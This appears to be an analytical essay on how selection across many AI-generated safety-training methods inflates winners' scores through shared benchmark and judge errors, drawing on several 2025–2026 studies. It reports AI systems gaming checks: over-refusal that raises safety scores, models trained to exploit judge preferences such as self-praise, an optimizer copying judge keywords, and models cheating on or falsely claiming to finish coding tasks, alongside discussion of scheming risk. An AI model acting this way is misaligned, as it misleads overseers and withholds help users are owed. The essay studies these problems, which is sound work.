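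Some correlation is unavoidable because all the candidates take the same test. If two candidates each pass half of the items and get the same result on 85% of them, their sampling noise has a correlation of 0.7. On a 200-item test, the best of 150 equally good candidates would then score 5.1 points above the average candidate, rather than the 9.3 points expected if the noise were uncorrelated.

### The error that every candidate keeps

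The shared part of the error has a standard deviation of √c · s_E, which at c = 0.8 is 89% of the total error's standard deviation. At this correlation, selection adds less than half as much error as it would if the candidates' errors were independent, but every candidate still has a large shared error.

In the 200-item example with a true spread of 5 points, sampling noise of 3.5 and independent systematic errors of 5, the shortfall at n = 150 was 12.5 points. If the systematic errors have a correlation of 0.8, selection adds an expected error of 7.0 points. The real gain rises from 8.4 points to 10.2, because less of the difference between scores is error. But the error the candidates share has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so on about one benchmark in six it would raise the expected shortfall to 11.5 points or more.

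Whether a shared error counts towards the selection shortfall depends on whether we average over repeated searches on one benchmark or over many benchmarks. A lab that repeats its search on one benchmark gets the same shared error every time, so the average gap between score and target includes all of it. Across many benchmarks, positive and negative shared errors could cancel, but they may not. If most safety benchmarks reward refusal, for example, methods that refuse more will look too good on most of them.

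No method that uses only the candidates' scores can detect or correct an error they all share, because the error moves the best, worst and average score equally. Shrinking the winner's score towards the average doesn't help, since the average contains the same error. This limit applies to the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks scores in this way. Pav simulated nine ways of estimating the winner's true value and found that James–Stein did best across many realistic settings and was fairly robust to correlation between strategies.

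Comparing candidates with the untrained model can remove some of the shared error. If a benchmark is too easy, the untrained model's score is inflated too, and the headroom formula subtracts most of the error. The comparison doesn't remove an error that training introduces in every candidate. For example, if every method makes the model sound more cautious and the benchmark scores caution as honesty, all the candidates would score above the baseline and appear more honest than the untrained model.

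### How similar the August methods were

Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods by training technique. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, in this case answers in which it didn't give in to the user. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Each of the ten failures had one dominant technique, but not always the same one. They attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure.

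The agents could still change methods. When working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they started mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and switched to preference optimization around the midpoint, once it performed better.

The methods' training data was similar too. Across all ten failures, 94% of methods used templates or other programmatic data, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the target model's own outputs. About half used all three. This is partly because the rules barred agents from taking training text from a stronger model.

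Different starting points didn't keep the methods diverse for long. In the 21 jailbreak searches that compared ways of using human ideas, teams received no human idea, one idea for all five agents, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs for each type of team. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy of each stretch of eleven methods. This measure of diversity is 0 bits if all the methods belong to the same family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common.

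Teams with five different ideas started at an entropy of 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three types of team were near 0.4 bits. That is about the entropy of a stretch with ten methods from one family and one from another, so the teams had almost stopped exploring other families. Neither type of human guidance improved the final score.

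The main runs varied more. On average, their entropy stayed at about half its maximum and declined slightly, although these figures come from longer stretches of 41 methods, which leave more room for variety. Most runs settled on one family partway through, but those on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept varying to the end.

### Assigning research directions

In the weak-to-strong study, assigned directions did prevent this convergence. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, one in which each agent received a different research direction and one in which none did. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and tracked how many each team was pursuing at a time. The undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The directed agents kept pursuing a wider range of approaches,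 improved faster and reached a higher final score.

Vague directions worked better than detailed ideas. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and these also clustered around self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering but didn't eliminate it.

It isn't clear why assigned directions worked here but human ideas didn't in the jailbreak experiment. The August agents received a finished proposal and were told to implement it faithfully, though they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Wen and colleagues gave their agents only broad directions. The tasks and the measures of diversity also differed, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

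Drawing candidates from more families can increase the winner's expected error. Suppose 150 equally good candidates have errors with a correlation of 0.8 within a family and none between families. If they all belong to one family, the winner's expected error is 1.2 standard deviations. With ten families of 15, it is about 2.2, because the pipeline can select the family with the most inflated scores.

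A diverse search has two advantages that may outweigh this drawback. It is more likely to include a family that really is better, and it lets researchers compare families. If ten families have similar benchmark scores but very different results on an independent audit, the benchmark scores must be misleading for some of them. Researchers who searched only one family could not make this comparison.

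### Similar methods may have different errors

None of these diversity figures measures c. "Preference optimization" describes how a method updates a model, but not what the model learns or how a benchmark mis-scores it. Two methods that both use self-distillation could produce models that refuse harmless requests at very different rates.

Two searches in which Chen and colleagues admitted only surprising methods suggest that the benchmarks may misjudge unusual methods differently from common ones. On power seeking, the winner matched the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but was much safer in the Petri audits. On sycophancy, the winner beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. However, there was only one such search per failure, and the audits measure the target imperfectly.

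Over-refusal is the best-documented error that many candidates shared. In the week-long search on the 32-billion-parameter model, 73 of the 340 scored candidates failed a gate, 69 of them for over-refusal. The highest-scoring rejected candidate scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the winner, and every candidate between them also refused too much. Ranking on the safety score alone would have put these models at the top. The gate rejected them because it measured refusal separately and compared it with the untrained model's.

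Even so, some of the error probably remained. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 means refusing plainly harmless requests, the winner scored 1.047 and the untrained model 1.011. The winner passed only because the lower end of its confidence interval was right at the limit. The gate therefore limited how much a candidate could gain from over-refusal but did not eliminate that gain.

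To estimate c, researchers would need to audit many candidates, including ordinary ones, with a test that has different weaknesses from the benchmark. They could then check whether the gap between benchmark and audit scores is similar for related methods. Like a held-out benchmark, the audit would miss errors common to both tests, including those of a shared judge model.

### The argument that automation makes shared errors worse

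The shared errors discussed so far are in trained models. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about shared errors in the research itself. They set aside deliberate sabotage and ask how well-meaning agents could still lead a lab to deploy a dangerous model.

Before deploying a new model, a lab needs an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely measure this by putting the model in a dangerous situation, so they have to decide what indirect evidence implies and how to combine it. Bowkis and colleagues call this work hard to supervise because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

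Research agents often share weights, training data and reward signals, so they may make the same mistakes. Human researchers also share biases and assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make errors more correlated.

They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for example, that the papers would lower the estimated risk from 50% to 0.1% if the theory is right and would leave it at 50% if the theory is wrong. With a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the risk is about 5%, fifty times the estimate that assumes the theory is right. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure.

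A larger volume of research also makes such dependencies harder to find. Several papers can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated, and reviewers may have to read the papers quickly. A lab could ask an agent to pick the most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's judgement.

Optimization makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid mistakes that reviewers catch, but not those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose such errors, but a lab that deploys a dangerous model because of one may not get the chance to run them.

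Indirect evidence supports the claim about shared training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of tests, when two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more, as did more accurate models. But the study used test questions, which don't capture many of the choices involved in research.

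It is also uncertain whether agents share more errors than human researchers do. In the August study, the best human idea for reducing deception and the best agent method used the same core mechanism of training the model to give its honest answer even under pressure. Some of the agents' similarity may come from the human literature they read.

The concern about volume depends on how a lab combines its evidence. If a lab averages ten equally reliable estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average's error is 91% as large as a single estimate's. With 1,000 estimates, it is 89% as large. More research therefore doesn't make the average worse, but a lab that assumed the errors were independent would expect 32% with ten estimates and 3% with 1,000, and would be far too confident.

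The evidence about hidden mistakes is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can produce misleading work, but they don't measure how much of it escapes review, because they count only the cases that someone caught.

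### Do benchmarks solve the problem?

Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because pre-specified tests replace open-ended human judgement. This is a good answer for ranking, because an agent can't raise its score by writing a persuasive paper, and 1,000 candidates are no harder to rank than ten.

However, when a benchmark replaces the human reviewer, selection favours mistakes that the benchmark misses, just as training on human approval favours mistakes that people miss. Someone also has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing, which Bowkis and colleagues consider one of the most important hard-to-supervise tasks.

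The two papers disagree less than the reply suggests. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which agents optimize metrics while humans set the goals and judge whether the improvements are real. The August study fits this description, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

The reply would become much weaker if agents also designed the benchmarks, which Bowkis and colleagues expect eventually. They warn that a flaw in an agent-designed metric would spread to all the research that optimizes it. Every candidate in every search on that metric would then share the error, so running more searches wouldn't expose it.

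## One judge used for every candidate

Many safety tests use the same *judge* for every candidate. A judge is a language model that reads and grades each answer or conversation. Pipelines often use one because a simple rule can check whether a number is correct but not whether a long answer is deceptive. Chen and colleagues used judges for some of their benchmarks and all of their Petri audits.

A judge adds systematic error and sampling noise, which Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) call bias and noise in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If a judge's ratings on a 10-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 1 between readings of the same conversation, the noise in an average over 548 conversations has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

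Averaging scores over more conversations doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge rates apologetic answers half a point too safe, a model that always apologises gains half a point no matter how many new conversations the judge scores.

A judge's fixed preference affects the ranking only if some candidates benefit from it more than others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts a whole training curve by a constant. This is a good reason to use the same judge for every candidate, because if different judges graded different candidates, one could win because its judge was lenient.

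### Averaging several judges

A lab can also have several judges grade every answer and average their scores. Suppose there are J judges, each with an error variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of c. The variance of the average is the sum of J variances and J(J−1) covariances, divided by J²:

variance of the average = [J·σ² + J(J−1)·c·σ²] / J² = σ² × (c + (1−c)/J)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves c unchanged. When c = 0.6, five judges leave 68% of a single judge's variance, and a hundred leave just over 60%. The five are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges (1/0.68), and adding more can't raise that above about 1.7 (1/0.6).

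In the 200-item example with independent systematic errors, the shortfall at n = 150 was 12.5 points. If all of the systematic error comes from the judge's preferences, replacing one judge with five at c = 0.6 lowers the shortfall to 10.5 points. Five judges with independent errors would lower it to 7.0.

### How often judges are wrong together

The best recent measurements of c come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked judges to pick the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. One group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Another had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

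| Judges | Test | Correlation of errors | Variance left | Variance left with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small-model judges (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench (general answers) | 0.21 | 29% | 21% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | Sentence inference | 0.39 | 46% | 39% |
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.56 | 71% | 56% |
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.60 | 73% | 60% |

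The percentages are relative to a single judge of the same kind, so the first row doesn't mean the small models make a better panel. On RewardBench, the three frontier judges' majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small-model judges.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. On RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Changing the prompt made no difference there either. The error correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07. A majority vote of six frontier judges and five small ones did better on the safety data than a vote of the three frontier judges alone (71% against 68%), but slightly worse on RewardBench.

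Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their estimate for the small models, but those judges were only about 63% accurate. The problem is much larger for accurate judges. If 3% of labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, the correlation would still be 0.32 for judges with a measured accuracy of 92%, compared with about 0.01 for judges at 63%. The 0.56 for frontier judges on RewardBench may therefore be too high.

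Two earlier studies also found shared errors, though their figures aren't directly comparable. On one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. This figure leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it can't be used as c. The study also compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs with a human's ratings. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies, but any quirk in the human's ratings would appear in all of those differences.

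In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges graded 39 models' answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and grade was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

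This favouritism may matter less within one search, because all the candidates start from the same model and probably resemble the judge about equally. But a training method that made the model more like the judge could still gain from it.

High agreement between judges can hide shared mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agreed on 93.6% of decisions about whether an agent had cheated on a task. In a small sample of deliberately difficult cases, the two judges agreed on 23 but matched the human label on only 18 of those. That sample doesn't measure how often the judges are wrong overall.

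These values all describe errors on single items, but selection depends on a method's average score over hundreds of items. Averaging removes most of a judge's isolated mistakes but leaves its consistent preferences. Two judges could share few isolated mistakes but most of their preferences, or the reverse. None of these studies measured how much judges share errors about whole training methods, so 0.6 is only a reasonable guess for a panel of frontier judges.

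### Training against a fixed judge

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a model can exploit a known preference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's scores and added a bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to produce the feature, and its total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

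The damage could exceed the benefit of training. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The models exploited a preference for a feature sooner if that feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. The most dangerous preferences may therefore be for features that usually accompany safety, such as a cautious tone, because ordinary training already makes those features more common.

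Using a second judge didn't always reveal the problem. In the experiments on following instructions, the model trained to praise itself scored 23.7 on an independent test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded some of the same features as the first judge.

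Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a better judge helps. They trained models to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. For each criterion that the training judge newly accepted, they checked whether a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected it. In the medical experiments, the panel's rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger training judge.

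Even good judges can't correct a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Every judge that uses the same rubric shares this error, so adding more such judges wouldn't remove it.

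Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that training on a plain average of several judges' scores was no better than training on the best single judge's scores. They got better results when they gave confident judges more weight and discarded answers on which the judges disagreed strongly.

In most of these experiments, the model received a grade for each of its answers over many training steps. An agent that sees only the final scores of a few hundred methods gets much less information about the judge. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case more like the second, in which an optimizer repeatedly modified an AI agent to improve a judge's score. The optimizer found keywords that the judge responded to, without any instruction to look for them, because copying them was an easier way to raise the score than doing better work.

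### When the audit was the score

The August study did not use Petri audits for selection in its main runs. In the runs on larger models, the agents optimized the audit score, so the judge's preferences could affect every selection.

The judge rated each candidate's 548 conversations on ten kinds of harm, including deception, sycophancy and help with dangerous tasks. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the headroom closed over the kinds that improved, then multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved:

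score = (number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed

A method that made half the possible improvement on five kinds of harm and none on the other five would score 25%. The main runs' formula would have given it zero, even if those other five had little room for improvement.

The agents lowered the average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the 72-billion-parameter one.

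| Result | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Highest score among rejected candidates | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Candidates rejected by a gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections that involved over-refusal | 69 | 84 |

Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the two models' scores, because each is relative to its own starting point.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring rejected candidate beat the winner on nine of the ten kinds of harm and did worse only on child safety. For example, it closed 43% of the headroom on help with dangerous tasks, compared with 9% for the winner. The judge's ratings on the ten kinds of harm showed almost no sign of a problem, because a model that refuses more looks safer on nearly all of them.

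The ten ratings also aren't independent, because one judge produced them all from the same conversations. A general preference for a cautious tone could therefore raise all of them together. About a third of the candidates for the 32-billion-parameter model improved on all ten ratings. But the winner closed 54% of the headroom on sexual content and only 12% on misinformation, so a preference for caution probably doesn't explain the whole result.

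### What the gates caught

Apart from the usual capability tests, the joint runs had four gates.

- *Coherence*: a word-counting rule detected babble.
- *Test awareness*: the judge looked for signs that the model knew it was in a test.
- *Regression*: no kind of harm could get significantly worse.
- *Over-refusal*: the judge rated each conversation for unjustified refusals, from 1 (none) to 10.

For the 72-billion-parameter model, 12 candidates scored above the winner but failed a gate, and the over-refusal gate rejected all of them. A capability test that doesn't use a judge also showed that the four highest scorers had become worse at school mathematics.

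The gate allowed few extra refusals in the audit conversations. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the winner's average over-refusal rating was 0.036 above the untrained model's, or about 20 points in total over 548 conversations. Five over-cautious refusals rated 5 would explain that difference. The candidate that scored 48.0 had an average rating of 1.871, which would require about 118 such refusals.

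The winner barely passed on both models. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the lower end of the winner's confidence interval was 1.004, and anything above 1.005 would have failed. Raising one conversation's rating by one point would raise the average by 0.0018, which is more than the winner's passing margin. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict "carries real measurement noise".

Luck at a gate can get a method selected, as can luck in the score. If a method is slightly over the gate's limit, agents can keep submitting small variations of it. If each variation has a one-in-five chance of passing, ten variations give an 89% chance that at least one passes. The pipeline then selects the highest scorer among the candidates that pass, and if refusing more raises the score, that candidate will often be near the limit.

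### What the gates could miss

The over-refusal gate used the same conversations as the safety score, and an auditor had designed them to provoke bad behaviour. They probably contained few everyday requests, so a model could become less helpful to ordinary users without failing the gate.

Using one judge for both the score and the gate also lets the same error affect both. The rubric gives the best over-refusal rating to refusals that clearly prevent harm, including refusals of requests with both harmless and harmful uses. If the judge mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, it can rate an unnecessary refusal as both safe and justified. The candidate would then gain on the score without a penalty at the gate.

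The gate for test awareness depends on what the model writes. Both untrained models were rated at or very near the minimum, but a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it would also get that rating.

The capability gates could miss moderate losses. In the main runs, a test score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the gate rejected a method. All ten winning methods lowered the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues say that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that capability is unchanged.

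Each gate tests for a problem the researchers expected. They added the over-refusal gate in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. If some other trait also raised the judge's scores and was almost as easy for a model to acquire, no gate would have tested for it.

### The early Opus 4.8 checkpoint

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 search for data to train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, using an audit as the objective. The best dataset contained about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

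The true difference is probably larger than 7 points. Sonnet 5's result was the best of more than 50 attempts on this audit, so it was partly selected for luck and for the judge's preferences. The released model's score was not selected this way.

The checkpoint had also already been trained on some alignment data, so the improvement didn't come from the 2,400 examples alone. Chen and colleagues warn that they trained for and measured only the ten failures, so the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

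### Was there still an independent check?

Once the audit was the objective, only the capability tests and the rule against babble remained outside the judge's control. These can show that a model still works, but not that it is safer. The published scores for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models come from a final re-audit, which may have reduced the effect of luck but would not have corrected for the judge's biases. Chen and colleagues report no results from a second judge or from separate safety benchmarks for the winners of the three joint searches.

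Checking the winners on benchmarks would have taken far fewer evaluations than using benchmarks throughout the search, because only one candidate per model would have needed the 30 to 50.

A second judge could also regrade the saved conversations of the winner and a sample of ordinary candidates. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from another model family similarly grades the same answers at regular intervals during training. If the two judges' ratings differ more for the winner than for the ordinary candidates, the search has probably exploited something that only the first judge rewards. People would still need to grade some of the conversations, because the second judge may share the first judge's preferences.

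## What automated alignment studies have measured

Nobody can observe the selection shortfall directly, because that would require a perfect measurement of the target. Researchers can instead score the winner of a search on tests the search didn't use. A lower score on the new tests can reflect luck on the original tests or systematic errors specific to them, but the new tests may also just be harder. The August study and the weak-to-strong study both include such comparisons.

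### The ten main runs

Chen and colleagues chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks but took their material from a different domain or from new scenarios. For deception, the scored tests pressured the model to contradict something it knows, so they used DeceptionBench, which gives the model new incentives to deceive. A test that tells the model to lie would have involved a different mechanism. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, they used InjecAgent, which tests models that use software tools.

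Two of the held-out tests come from the same benchmarks as scored tests, because the researchers couldn't find separate ones. The held-out test for power seeking uses new games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that also supplied scored tests. The held-out test for privacy covers European data-protection law and comes from a benchmark whose other parts the evaluator scored. Both held-out tests probably share most of the systematic errors of the corresponding scored tests.

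For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If training had made no difference to those benchmarks, all ten results would come out this way about once in a thousand times, so at least some of the improvement carried over. But this is a weak test, because a method that closed 82% of the headroom on the scored benchmarks and only 5% on the held-out one would also beat the untrained model.

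Chen and colleagues then applied a selected method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. However, they tested the larger model on the same held-out benchmark they had used to pick the method from the top three, which weakens this evidence. If the benchmark happened to contain questions that suited the method, some of the same luck could raise the larger model's score. This effect is probably small because they had only three methods to choose from.

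The Petri audits are a cleaner test because nobody selected on them in the main runs. The auditor talked to each model for one, three or five turns, and a judge rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. On the larger models, the selected methods did at least as well as the untrained versions.

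The audits and the benchmarks share some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues told the auditor to look for the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure, so a poor definition of failure would affect both. In the jailbreak audit, the auditor always makes a request with a harmful aim and a clear refusal gets the best rating, so a model that refused everything would probably do very well.

### Audits along the leaderboard

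For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, because auditing only the winner can't show whether the last part of the search made the model any safer. They ranked every method that had passed the capability gates and scored above zero, took one method from each of four positions, and ran 100 three-turn audits on each.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
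|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings are safer. On prompt injection, the middle method's rating was 6.2 points lower than the untrained model's, and the winner's was 6.6 points lower. On deception, the middle method was slightly safer than the winner, though the difference is well within the noise. In their main text, Chen and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that audit results improve as benchmark scores rise. That is true across the whole range of scores but not clearly so in the upper half, which matters most for selection.

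The Gaussian model assumes that scores and target values are both normally distributed, so the expected target value rises in a straight line with the score. The deception winner ranked at the 99th percentile, which in a normal distribution is nearly as far above the middle as the 1st percentile is below it. The deception rating improved by 2.7 points from the 1st percentile to the middle, so the model predicts a further improvement of about 2.5 points from the middle to the winner. Instead, the rating got 0.2 points worse, and the confidence intervals allow for an improvement of at most about 0.65 points.

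The scale could explain the flattening for prompt injection, since a method rated 2.5 can improve by only 1.5 points. The deception ratings were far from the scale's limit.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the apparent plateau in audit ratings and say that their data can't distinguish between them. The benchmarks may have reached their limit, so that further gains on them no longer correspond to anything the audit measures. The small models may have reached their own limit, because a model with a few billion parameters and half an hour of training may not be able to become much safer without losing capability. Or the audit rating may still be improving with the logarithm of the benchmark score, which would look like a plateau on a linear axis.

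Only the first explanation implies a growing selection shortfall that should worry a lab. Under the second, the benchmark score would also overstate further progress, but selecting on it would have sacrificed little safety, because no other method would have been much safer.

Eight methods are too few to settle the question, mainly because there is only one method at each position on the leaderboard. Two methods with the same benchmark score could easily differ by a point in the audit, and swapping one for the other would change the shape of the curve. The confidence intervals don't cover this, since they reflect only how much one method's rating varies between conversations.

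Ratings of a single method also vary widely between conversations. The deception intervals imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points between two methods, researchers would need about 1,000 audits of each.

A percentile also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. Agents in an adaptive search often submit small variations on the current leader, so many methods may score almost as well as the winner. In that case, we would expect the middle-ranked and top-ranked methods to perform similarly in the audit, even if the benchmarks were excellent.

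In the audit, the deception method at the 1st percentile of the leaderboard was significantly less safe than the untrained model (8.1 compared with 7.5). Yet its positive score meant it had improved slightly on every scored benchmark. Chen and colleagues conclude that a barely positive score isn't evidence of a safety gain.

We can also put the winners' audit results on a scale like that of the benchmarks by calculating how much of the distance to a perfect rating of 1 they covered. The deception winner covered 28% of that distance, although its search had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. The prompt-injection winner covered 86%, and its search had closed 79%. Audit ratings of the worst moment in a conversation aren't in the same units as benchmark pass rates, so the difference between these percentages doesn't measure a shortfall. But the prompt-injection result held up far better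 in the audit than the deception result, even though the two searches were of similar size and reached similar benchmark scores.

One possible reason is that the deception benchmarks were less varied. All three were parts of MASK, a single benchmark of honesty under pressure, whereas the prompt-injection tests came from two sources. The two failures also involved different models and audits, so this is only a guess.

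### Searching on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly by giving some teams only one benchmark to improve. The first team worked on prompt injection and saw scores only from Open Prompt Injection. Chen and colleagues then retrained the winning method from its source code and scored it on the other tests.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed by the winner |
|---|---|
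| Open Prompt Injection (scored in the search) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (held out) | 69.4% |

The method was slightly harmful on one Tensor Trust test and barely helped on the other. From these two results, Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the surface features of one benchmark. However, it did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it came from.

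The method might be better described as working against one type of attack. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent hide instructions in material that the model processes for a user. The Tensor Trust attacks come from an online game in which players try to break a model's defences. A method could easily make a model ignore instructions inside a document without making it resist a player who attacks it directly.

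The result shows that a single held-out benchmark can mislead. A lab that checked this winner only on InjecAgent would have seen a drop of 1.5 percentage points and concluded that the improvement was general. If the lab had used only one of the Tensor Trust tests, it would have concluded that the method was worthless outside the original benchmark.

The second experiment used the three jailbreak teams scored on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, respectively. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then evaluated each team's winner on the three scores its team had not seen. The average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one score rose while two fell.

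The paper calls all three of these "refusal benchmarks", but according to a figure caption in the blog version by Chen and colleagues, one of them is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. This score checks for over-refusal and tends to fall when a model becomes more cautious. An average near zero could therefore hide a real safety gain on one benchmark that a loss of helpfulness cancelled out.

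This weakens the claim that almost nothing carried over but doesn't overturn it. Only one of the three scores rose, so no winner could have improved on both of the safety benchmarks its team hadn't seen. A general improvement in jailbreak resistance should have raised the scores on both.

### The weak-to-strong study

The April study, by Wen and colleagues, measured how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The weak teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer.

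Their metric, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), compares the student with two reference points. One is the weak teacher, and the other is the strong model after training on correct labels:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% after learning only from the teacher has a PGR of 0.75. PGR is calculated like headroom closed, except that the upper end is the strong model's score with correct labels rather than a perfect score.

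The agents' best method scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human-tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues call the test set held out because the agents had no access to its labels, but they note that unlimited submissions turned it into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore a selected score, like the top score on a leaderboard in the August study.

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the best methods also worked for judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They could tune settings such as the learning rate but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming.

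The best method's PGR was 0.97 on the chat test, and it fell by 0.03 on mathematics and 0.50 on programming. Luck on the chat test is a poor explanation for this difference. If luck had inflated the original score, it would have disappeared on both new tasks, and the two scores should have fallen by similar amounts. PGR is not strictly comparable between tasks, since each has its own reference points, but a difference this large suggests that the method suited mathematics much better than programming.

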